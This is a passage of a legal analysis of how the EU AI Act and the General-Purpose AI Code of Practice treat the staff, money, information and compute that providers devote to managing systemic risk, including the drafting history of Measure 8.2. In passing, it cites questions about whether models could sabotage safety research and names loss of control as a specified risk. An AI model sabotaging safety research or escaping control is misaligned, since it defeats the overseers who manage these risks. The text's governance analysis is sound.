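# Resource obligations for managing systemic risk under the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

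## Who is bound, and what the AI Act says about resources

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its provisions deal with AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and on which other companies build such products. The Act classifies the most capable of these as models with systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes ways to meet those duties.

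The work takes specialists, money and a good deal of computing power. Article 55, which contains the extra duties, mentions none of them. It requires four results from the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market) and has no rule on staff, budget or compute. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, the provider must:

- "perform model evaluation" with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, i.e. deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
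- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources;
- "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The AI Act requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, incidents to be reported without undue delay, and cybersecurity to be at an adequate level. It sets no standard of quality for the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is the broadest of the four duties and probably the most expensive.

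These obligations add to the duties that the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out for every provider of a general-purpose model, which are technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. None of these duties mentions resources either, though Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission.

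### Which models and companies the duties reach

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build with it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which means the threshold rises as those models improve.

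A model comes under Article 55 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take between eleven and twelve days. According to Steptoe, the AI Office's indicative threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is 10^23 operations, a hundred times lower.

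The 10^25 threshold is still law but may change. It appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* copies from the EU's official database. That text includes the amendments made that July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and in May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review. For a company just above the threshold, an increase would matter more than any argument about the meaning of Article 55, because it would remove the presumption that makes the company subject to that article.

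It is a little odd that the Act uses a threshold for training compute to determine who is covered, but sets no number, or even a principle, for the compute that goes into testing a model.

The European Commission's main page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, does not say how many providers this covers, referring only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Its July 2025 announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, refers to "a limited number". The list of companies that signed the Code does not show how many are covered either, since any provider of a general-purpose model may sign it.

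The AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. This rule is in Article 2(1)(a), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties in Article 53, but under Article 53(2) this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

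It is less clear when the duty begins. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until a model reaches the market, yet Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that may stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile them is to say that the duty arises when the model reaches the market but also covers risks from its earlier development. A provider can hardly show on release day that it has evaluated a model unless it set aside people and computing power well before. It is harder to say whether the Act covers models that a company keeps in-house. The Commission's FAQ treats them as covered if they serve internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union, which leaves purely internal research models outside.

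### Dates

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 113, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 101 took effect on the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's investigative powers over these providers, set out in Chapter IX, started on the same date. For the first year, nobody could enforce the providers' duties with a fine.

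Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from the legal newsletter SCL, summarises the scheme as enforcement from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The extra time applies to each model separately, so a provider with one model from early 2025 and another from 2026 already owes the full duties for the second. The same people will usually look after both.

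### Where the Act does mention resources

Elsewhere in the Act, and in the 2026 amending regulation, lawmakers did write about resources.

| Provision | Who must act | Wording on resources |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(l) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "resource management, including security-of-supply related measures" |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers (users) of high-risk AI systems | overseers must have "the necessary support" |
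| Article 57(4) | Member States, for the authorities that run test environments for AI | "sufficient resources" |
| Recital 29 of the 2026 Omnibus | The Commission, for its own AI Office | "adequate human, financial and technical resources" |
| Article 55(1) | Providers of models with systemic risk | none |

High-risk AI systems are those used in sensitive fields or built into regulated products. Their providers must run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures that must include resource management. The next item, Article 17(1)(m), adds an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The European Commission's *Article 17*, which labels every passage that the Omnibus changed, shows no change to either item. It does show a change to Article 17(2), which scales how these aspects are implemented to the size of the provider's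 organisation, in particular for small and medium-sized companies and now also for "small mid-caps", the next size up. Providers must still keep the required degree of rigour.

The phrase "resource management" is unspecific, and people who have to apply it have added detail. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, takes it to mean that the provider supplies adequate personnel and technical resources. It also points to a draft European standard, prEN 18286, that turns Article 17 into detailed requirements. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has about two pages on resource management and about seven on the accountability framework.

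Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page in May 2026. According to EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the paragraph opens with the same words in the consolidated text of July 2026. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. Lawmakers could therefore require support for the people doing a job and still let the employer decide what that support consists of.

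None of these provisions sets a numerical requirement, so their contrast with Article 55 is limited. But the high-risk rules do list resources as a topic, so an auditor can ask for the part of the quality management file that covers them. Article 55 has no explicit rule on resources. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, the Act's catalogue of sensitive uses, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers covered by Article 55 are already bound by its duties.

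### Does a duty to mitigate imply the means?

Article 55 contains no rule on resources, and the simplest reading is that a provider may spend as much or as little as it likes as long as it achieves the four results. Lawmakers could have written such a rule, as they did for high-risk providers, deployers and public authorities. In 2026 they reopened the Act and added a recital on the AI Office's own staffing, but the reference page *Article 55* records no change to that article since adoption.

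There is also a policy case for this. Headcount is a poor measure of safety work, since ten people with good automated tools may test a model better than fifty without them. A staffing rule would also soon be out of date, because the tools change every few months.

The opposing view is that the duty to mitigate a risk already includes a duty to have the means to do so, much as a duty to keep a bridge safe includes a duty to pay for inspections. To carry out the four duties, somebody has to design the evaluations, run them on expensive hardware, read the results, and watch for incidents so that the company can report them without undue delay. A provider that missed an evaluation also could not plead a shortage of staff, because Article 55 has no exception for it.

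The two sides can agree up to this point, but they disagree about a provider that has produced all four results on paper with a team that looks much too small. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible risks, not to ensure that no harm occurs, and whether the mitigation was good enough is a matter of judgement. An inspector enforcing a pollution limit can measure the outflow and ignore the size of the factory's environmental department. Systemic risk has no equivalent measurement, and the worst outcomes are rare enough that a year without an incident is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Because the quality of the work is so hard to observe directly, resources become part of the evidence for it, and a supervisor will want to know who did the assessment, how long they had and what tests they could run.

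This supports the second view, but it does not make thin resourcing an infringement by itself. If a very small team did evaluate the model to the state of the art, mitigate the risks, report incidents promptly and secure the model, its size would not breach Article 55. A finding against the provider would have to identify which of these four duties it failed, with the lack of staff or compute as part of the proof. Article 55 also has no proportionality rule like the one in Article 17(2), which adjusts for the provider's size, so a small company with a systemic-risk model must achieve the same four results as a large one, even with fewer resources.

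### The legal status of the Code

The AI Act bears on resources through Article 56, on codes of practice. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks, and should contain key performance indicators where appropriate. The indicators and the related reporting must reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. This mandate would have allowed a staffing or spending indicator, but the Code's commitment, in Measure 8.2, is only to "appropriate" resources for the people responsible for systemic risk.

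The Code is voluntary. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, notes that it is not legally binding and serves as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". A provider can cite that phrase to argue that Measure 8.2 cannot add a resourcing duty that the Act lacks. A critic can answer that if the measure adds nothing new, it must describe something Article 55 already requires, and that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But this does not show that Article 55 requires Measure 8.2, because a set of measures can be enough to show compliance without each one being necessary. Still, providers can learn from the confirmation what the supervisor regards as normal practice.

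Following the Code, including Measure 8.2, does not guarantee compliance with Article 55 either. Article 55(2) permits providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard will give providers a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Article 55(2) attaches no such presumption to a code, and the Code's statement of objectives acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

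Until July 2026, the Commission could make a code more than voluntary by approving it through an implementing act and giving it general validity across the Union. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission can still set common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it has found this one adequate, so for now the clause on resources applies only to the companies that accept it.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

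Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were in the first group of signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's list in September 2026 had only 21 names. It included those four, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias. The Commission notes on its page that some signatories may not appear immediately, but such a delay would better explain a short list in the first weeks than one a year later.

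A provider can sign the code without making a commitment on systemic risk. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may adhere only to the Article 53 duties, unless it explicitly asks to join the full code. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.2, has no practical effect on a provider that limits its adherence in this way.

xAI did the reverse and signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It has therefore accepted the clause on resources, and must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

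Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and neither it nor the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are on the list of signatories. Any of these companies that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market must still achieve the same four results as OpenAI or Google. Signatories can point to the Code to show compliance, and the Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty in return. Under Article 55(2), everyone else must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Commission assesses signatories and non-signatories alike, since it has exclusive competence over general-purpose models and no national authority can rule differently.

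The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are not legally binding, but as Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, they reflect the Commission's interpretation and will guide its enforcement. One method they suggest to non-signatories is a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code and accounts for the differences. A provider that does this will have to address Measure 8.2. It may point to its own staff and budgets, or it may argue that its evaluations, mitigations, incident reports and security are sufficient evidence of compliance. Nothing in Article 55 rules out the second answer, provided the results are good enough to persuade the Commission without any account of the resources behind them.

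## How the resource clause was drafted, November 2024 to July 2025

Measure 8.2 calls for "appropriate" resources but gives no amounts. The earlier drafts were more specific and at one point contained percentages. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025. The final Code followed on 10 July 2025.

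Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the drafts with legal advice from the AI Office. Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance, whose part of the Code included the resource clause. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The first draft covered responsibility for systemic risk in several measures. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged these into a single commitment. The drafters explained in their notes that this was meant to also suit companies without a separate board and executive team. They adopted the term "management body", citing Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2024 they also added performance indicators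 to the commitment, because stakeholders had suggested stronger oversight such as internal audit, but the indicators lasted less than twelve weeks.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | "sufficiently well-staffed risk function", as an indicator | "human resources" | human resources |
| Money | engineering budgets, for evaluators only | "financial resources" | financial resources |
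| Compute | for evaluators only | "computational resources", plus compute for evaluators | computational resources, plus compute for evaluators |
| Who checks | a six-monthly assessment, reported to the board | the management body, plus a yearly assessment that covers resources | the management body; the Framework assessment does not name resources |
| Standards that count as compliance | none | ISO or NIST | none |

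### The indicators of December 2024

The second draft had three levels: commitments, measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for tracking whether a signatory had met them. Under Commitment 14, signatories would allocate "appropriate levels of responsibility and resources" across the company, from the management body down to the product and development teams. Three "potential" indicators came with it:

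- **KPI 14.1** concerned the executives. A larger company would have a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, with "a sufficiently well-staffed risk function". A small or medium-sized company would have one named executive with "sufficient staffing, time, and support".
- **KPI 14.2** concerned the board. Specific people, for example in a risk or audit committee, would have "adequate resources" to oversee risk management. They would also receive at least all the information that the company documents for the authorities. In larger companies, an internal audit team would report directly to them.
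- **KPI 14.3** was a positive result in a periodic assessment, i.e. a conclusion that the company had allocated appropriate responsibility and resources.

"Sufficient", "adequate" and "well-staffed" are no easier to measure than "appropriate", but the indicators did add a named officer with a team, a reporting line from audit to the board, and a written conclusion that someone could read later.

That conclusion would have come from the assessment in Commitment 15. At least every six months, signatories would examine whether the "policies, resources, and mitigations" in their Framework were still proportional to the risks of the models they planned to release in the next nine months. A company's own staff could do this assessment, so the company could have met KPI 14.3 by approving its own budget. KPI 15.4 separately called for a positive result from an external auditor.

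The numerical targets were in Commitment 10, on collecting evidence about risks. Two of them concerned model elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for instance with better prompts, extra tools or further training. The target for engineering hours spent on elicitation was 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project for the highest tier of risk (KPI 10.4.1) and 33% for lower tiers (KPI 10.4.2). Another target was for exploratory safety research to take up 10% of all research hours, or zero for small companies and for providers that release only open-source models (KPI 10.7.1).

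These targets would have required a lot of work. In a company with 500 full-time researchers, 10% of research hours is the time of 50 people. The elicitation targets were also unclear. If a company's largest commercial project takes 40,000 engineering hours, a 75% target could mean 30,000 hours in total or, because the indicator was an average over evaluations, 30,000 hours for each evaluation. On the second reading, a company with four evaluations would have to spend 120,000 hours, three times the work of its largest project. The text of Measure 10.4 referred to "roughly matching" the effort on leading non-safety research, which suggests that the drafters meant something closer to the first reading.

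Under Measure 10.9, signatories would give all evaluators, internal or external, "enough time, model access, engineering support, and compute budget" to work to a rigorous scientific standard, but the measure specified no amounts. Commitment 17 required adequate resources for handling serious incidents. Under Measure 10.8, on sharing evaluation tools with other companies, signatories would consider adding engineers and support staff for this work while keeping their safety researchers' workload the same.

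### What the drafters changed in March 2025

The drafters removed every performance indicator from the Code. The drafting plan in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) says that they sharpened the reporting commitments instead and that indicators should not be expected in the final version. Article 56 of the AI Act allowed this because it calls for indicators only where appropriate.

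The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives different reasons for different indicators. Some stakeholders had found Commitment 14 too prescriptive, partly because they read its indicators as compulsory, which the drafters said "was not our intention in drafting". Counting engineering hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many providers, and the drafters added that it "would not be sufficient either". They dropped the 10% target because it was open to specification gaming, in which a company meets a target without serving its purpose. A company could, for example, relabel ordinary research as exploratory safety work. It could also have gamed the elicitation target by splitting its largest project in two.

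When the drafters removed the indicators, they also wrote the first separate measure on resources, Measure II.10.2. Under it, management bodies would "oversee the allocation of appropriate resources" to the people responsible for systemic risk, in proportion to the level of that risk. The measure listed four kinds: human resources, financial resources, access to information and knowledge, and computational resources. Commitment 14 had named neither money nor computing power, and the earlier list of resources had been in optional indicators rather than in the text of a measure.

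The drafters also added an easy way to comply, after stakeholders had asked which existing standards they could use. A signatory would meet Measure II.10.2 if it followed the relevant section of ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, two international standards on risk management, or the "Manage" part of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. But general guidance on risk management mostly leaves the company to judge how many resources it needs, so a signatory might have complied by following a good procedure and still ended up with a very small team.

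The neighbouring measure on responsibilities still listed the Chief Risk Officer as an example of who might support and monitor risk management. A "central risk function" was to help this person "as appropriate", but the measure no longer included the words "sufficiently well-staffed".

The provisions on evaluators became more demanding. Measure II.4.11, the successor to Measure 10.9, called for adequate compute budgets, including for long runs and re-runs, appropriate staffing and sufficient engineering support. It suggested 20 business days as a sign that a team had enough time. The drafters noted that they had extended this measure "a lot" because it now had to guide both internal and external assessments. They evidently did not object in principle to specifying resources in detail, or even to giving a number, where they thought it would help.

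### What changed between March and July

The third draft kept the question about resources from Commitment 15. Under Measure II.9.3, signatories would consider at least every 12 months whether the "measures, procedures, resources, and mitigations" in their Framework remained proportionate to the risks of the models they planned for the coming year. They would give the result to the board and, unredacted, to the AI Office, each within five business days. The AI Office would therefore have received a regular written answer about resources from every signatory.

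The corresponding provision in the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), Measure 1.3, still requires signatories to assess whether their Framework is adequate and whether they are adhering to it, but it does not mention resources. That mention was removed in the last four months of drafting, well after the indicators were removed.

The final text has no notes on changes, so the reasons can only be inferred. The most likely reason is simplification. In March the drafters reported complaints, mainly from providers, that the assessments in the second draft would create "too much paperwork" without a matching gain in safety. By then they had already cut the assessments back, and they said they expected to streamline them further. They may also have thought the question redundant once a separate measure dealt with resources, or somebody may have objected to the word.

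The other late change went in the opposite direction. Measure 8.2 kept the four kinds of resources, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also lists in its summary of the Code. But following ISO or NIST standards no longer settles whether a signatory's resources are appropriate, though the signatory can still use those standards to organise its work.

The definition of "appropriate" was also added late, as the third draft's glossary had no entry for the word. The drafters had explained in the plans for both the second and third drafts that a proportionate measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. The final glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but does not mention burden. This difference does not support strong conclusions, because the plans were about how to write the Code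 and the glossary is about how to apply it.

### What companies and civil society asked for

The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. In their notes, they describe the objections in general terms, usually as the view of "some stakeholders", without naming anyone.

One detailed industry response to the third draft is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It has no named author but probably comes from Microsoft, because its page in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2025) has the same time stamp, to the second, as a change to Microsoft's entry in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The submission does not mention Measure II.10.2. It objects to rules on how a company must use its resources, such as required qualifications for evaluators, compulsory external assessment, and an early adequacy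 assessment for each new model. It also proposes less emphasis on giving outside experts specific compute or assessment resources.

The argument behind these requests is that "finite risk management resources" should go where they reduce risk the most, and that prescriptive rules divert them. This is fair in the short run, because a company cannot hire twenty experienced evaluators in a month, and an evaluator who spends a week on a form loses a week of testing. The argument is weaker over a year or two, because the company then decides the size of its risk budget, which is the decision the resource clause addresses.

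Others objected to the burden of the Code as a whole. Twelve digital-industry associations considered the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the Act's wording, but still objected to extensive and vague testing duties.

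According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code and had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on. The drafters confirm in their notes that they cut the periodic assessments because of complaints from providers. There is no similar evidence that complaints affected the list of resources, which grew during the same months.

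Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that if providers put great effort into a few favoured categories of risk, they would probably leave risks with better recent evidence "under-resourced". A clause on total resources does not solve this, since a provider can have a large budget and spend nearly all of it on one kind of risk.

### What the drafting history can prove

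If the AI Office criticises a signatory for having a risk team of three people, the signatory might reply that the Code cannot require a "sufficiently well-staffed" team, because the drafters once proposed those words and then deleted them.

This reply is weak because the drafters had never intended the indicator to be compulsory, so deleting it removed no obligation. They also deleted all the other indicators, including KPI 12.6.1, under which every copy of a model's unreleased weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) would have security protections. Nobody would conclude from that deletion that signatories may now leave some copies unprotected. In the same draft, the drafters also wrote "human resources" into the measure itself.

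The drafting history helps a signatory more if the AI Office tries to read a fixed ratio, such as 10% of research hours, into the word "appropriate", because the drafters considered such ratios and rejected them for substantive reasons. But the drafters also thought that a target for engineering hours "would not be sufficient either", so the signatory can hardly argue that they meant a company below 75% was doing enough.

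There is less evidence about the change to Measure 1.3, because it came without an explanation. Measure 8.2 still applies in full, so signatories have the same duty to allocate appropriate resources even without the question in the yearly assessment. In practice, the change affects the evidence available to an inspector. The third draft would have required a signatory to record, before each year's new models, whether its resources were keeping up, and an inspector could have compared that record with what happened afterwards. The final text makes this record optional, so a signatory can write an assessment that never discusses staff or compute.

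There are limits to how far anyone should rely on the drafts. The drafters warned in December 2024 that unchanged text was not necessarily final, and that a missing indicator might only reflect a lack of time. The July 2025 text is the one that the companies signed and that the Commission and the AI Board found adequate.

The old indicators may still be useful as examples. A signatory with a Chief Risk Officer, a staffed risk team and an audit line to the board can point out that the drafters once proposed this arrangement as a sign of compliance. A signatory that organises the work differently does not breach its commitments by doing so, but it will need another way to show that its resources are appropriate.

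## Appropriate resources for those responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.2)

Under Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk (Measure 8.1), allocate appropriate resources to those people (Measure 8.2), and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Measure 8.2 depends on Measure 8.1 because a company cannot judge whether its risk staff have enough resources until it has decided who they are and what they must do.

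### Who is responsible under Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities, though a signatory may add others. This section illustrates the four with Northmoor, an invented company with 1,200 employees, one model above the compute threshold and a board of eight directors.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it at Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | the board's risk committee |
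| Ownership | managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | the Head of Research and the Head of Product, who delegate parts of the work to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | helping the owners and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments | the Chief Risk Officer |
| Assurance | giving the board an opinion on whether the company's risk processes are adequate | the Head of Internal Audit, with an outside audit firm |

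A signatory must spread these responsibilities across five levels, as far as suits its structure: the management body in its supervisory function (or another independent body, such as a council), the management body in its executive function, operational teams and, if the company has them, internal assurance providers and external assurance providers. A German stock corporation has separate boards for the supervisory and executive functions. In an American company, the directors supervise and the officers run the business, and an officer need not sit on the board. The Code's examples of executives include a vice president, which suggests that officers who are not directors count as part of the management body.

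A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions, as appropriate for its risks. Northmoor meets all four. A board committee has oversight. The executives who run the business that creates the risks also own those risks, because they are the people who can delay a training run or change a product. The Head of Internal Audit has an audit team and outside help.

The remaining condition is that the Chief Risk Officer must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. If Northmoor gave this job to its Head of Research, that person would be checking their own decisions and would have to choose between a launch date and a longer risk assessment. Northmoor would then lose the presumption and have to show that its arrangement works. It would not automatically breach Measure 8.1, which requires only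 that responsibilities are clear and suitably allocated.

Summaries tend to lose this distinction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared eight developers' policies with the Code and restated several of the conditions as things signatories "will" do. This makes Measure 8.1 sound stricter than it is.

The presumption also covers only Measure 8.1, not the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both say signatories have one.

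Northmoor could meet all four conditions and still manage its risks badly if, for example, its Chief Risk Officer had only two analysts and no access to the model until the week of its release. Measure 8.2 of the Code addresses this problem.

### The four kinds of resources

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The allocation "will include" the four kinds of resources carried over from the third draft: people, money, information and computing power.

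Under the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a list that is a minimum and open to additions. A signatory therefore cannot leave out any of the four listed resources, for instance by hiring many analysts but giving them no computing power. It may also have to provide resources that are not on the list, most obviously time, which the Code lists separately for evaluation teams. For example, a Chief Risk Officer who also runs the legal department may have a generous budget but very little time for systemic risk.

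The text does not require every function to receive all four kinds, since the list describes the allocation as a whole. A board committee hardly needs its own processors. At Northmoor, the categories might mean the following:

| | People | Money | Information and knowledge | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight (risk committee) | a director or adviser who understands model evaluations | fees for independent advice | full Model Reports, incident reports, and any requests for resources that executives turned down | normally none |
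| Ownership (Heads of Research and Product) | engineers who build safeguards, staff on call for incidents | a safety budget that product teams cannot draw on | evaluation results, data on how customers use the model | capacity for safety training and for testing safeguards |
| Support and monitoring (Chief Risk Officer) | risk analysts, specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | a budget separate from research | research plans, usage logs, direct access to the model | capacity for risk assessments and for monitoring use |
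| Assurance (Head of Internal Audit) | auditors who can read technical evidence | an audit budget, including outside auditors' fees | access to records, meetings and researchers | a small amount, to repeat a sample of evaluations |

These entries are illustrations and do not come from the Code. The closest thing to a published explanation of the list is *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Under human resources, it adds that staff should have the skills, training and domain knowledge for their tasks, but it adds nothing under money or compute. Under information, it lists ten questions that the responsible people should be able to answer, including whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, whether its models could sabotage safety research,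 and how much compute goes to projects that are secret within the company.

METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and is not METR's recommendation, so it has no authority as an interpretation of the Code. But I think the template is right to cover information at length. Withholding information costs a company nothing and doesn't show up in its budget or accounts, so a risk team can look well funded and still be unable to do its job.

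Wide access can also conflict with security. Under Commitment 6, signatories limit how many people have direct access to unreleased model weights, so they will have a legitimate reason to object if an auditor asks to see everything. The Code resolves this conflict for evaluation teams by requiring both adequate access and security measures suited to that access. Northmoor could do the same for its auditors, for example with supervised sessions on company machines.

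The need for compute can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Suppose Northmoor checks every reply with a small monitoring model that uses 2% as much compute as the main one. If traffic triples within a year, monitoring needs three times the compute, or the Chief Risk Officer must start checking only a sample. An ample compute budget can therefore become too small within months, and a board that reviews it once a year would probably miss this.

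### What makes resources appropriate

Under the glossary's definition of "appropriate", resources must be both suitable and necessary. A team too small to carry out the required assessments is not suitable, so the first test sets a minimum. The second sets a maximum, because a signatory need not pay for things the work does not require.

The definition also mentions best practice, the state of the art, and newer methods that go beyond it. Best practice means what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the state of the art is more advanced than that. The better inference from this is that the work often has to be state of the art, as recital (a) recognises, and that the resources must be enough for work of that quality. It would go too far to infer that every signatory must match the staffing of the leading companies, because the definition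 refers to processes, measures and methods, not headcount. What other companies spend is still evidence of what state-of-the-art work takes.

Measure 8.2 ties resources to risk. It does not mention revenue, profit or research spending, so it does not imply that a company should spend a fixed percentage of any of them. Suppose two companies have models with the same systemic risks, and managing those risks well costs each company €40 million a year. If one spends €4 billion a year on research and the other €200 million, that is 1% of the first company's research spending and 20% of the second's. A rule requiring 5% of research spending would make the larger company spend €200 million, five times what the work needs, and let the smaller one spend only €10 million.

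Ratios can still be useful as evidence. If Northmoor's research budget grew tenfold while its risk team stayed the same size, the board should be able to explain why. Commercial success and risk are also connected, since the Code lists a model's reach among the factors that can increase a risk. But risk can rise sharply without any change in revenue, for instance when a new model is much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

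The resources needed also vary over time. Under recital (c), the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risks at each point in the model's lifecycle, and signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Northmoor could reasonably have a larger team in the months before a release than afterwards, as long as it keeps enough people to monitor the model and handle incidents.

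The main weakness of this yardstick is that the signatory itself estimates the probability and severity of each risk and, as CSET points out, decides what level of risk is acceptable. An understaffed team may run few tests, find little, and report a low risk, which then appears to justify the understaffing. The Code partly protects against this by requiring signatories to assess four specified risks in every case (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation), allow a safety margin for weak testing, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators.

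A company can decide how many resources to put into mitigation based on the risks it has found. During assessment, it does not yet know which risks are real, so it has to allocate resources based on the risks the model might plausibly pose.

People also disagree about which risks count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes tension during the negotiations between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal concern for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The Code is a compromise that recognises fundamental rights as a type of risk but barely mentions them in the four specified risks. This affects hiring, because a company that concentrates on the four will look for biologists and security engineers, while one that takes the broader list seriously will also need lawyers and social scientists. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*,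 argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". If so, a resource duty that depends on systemic risk will be uncertain too.

### Must the board consider the allocation, or must it be enough?

Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits a legal commentary on the Act, has said that many of the Act's most important provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The same is true of Measure 8.2, which could be read as requiring only that a signatory's board properly consider the allocation of resources, or as requiring that the allocation actually be enough.

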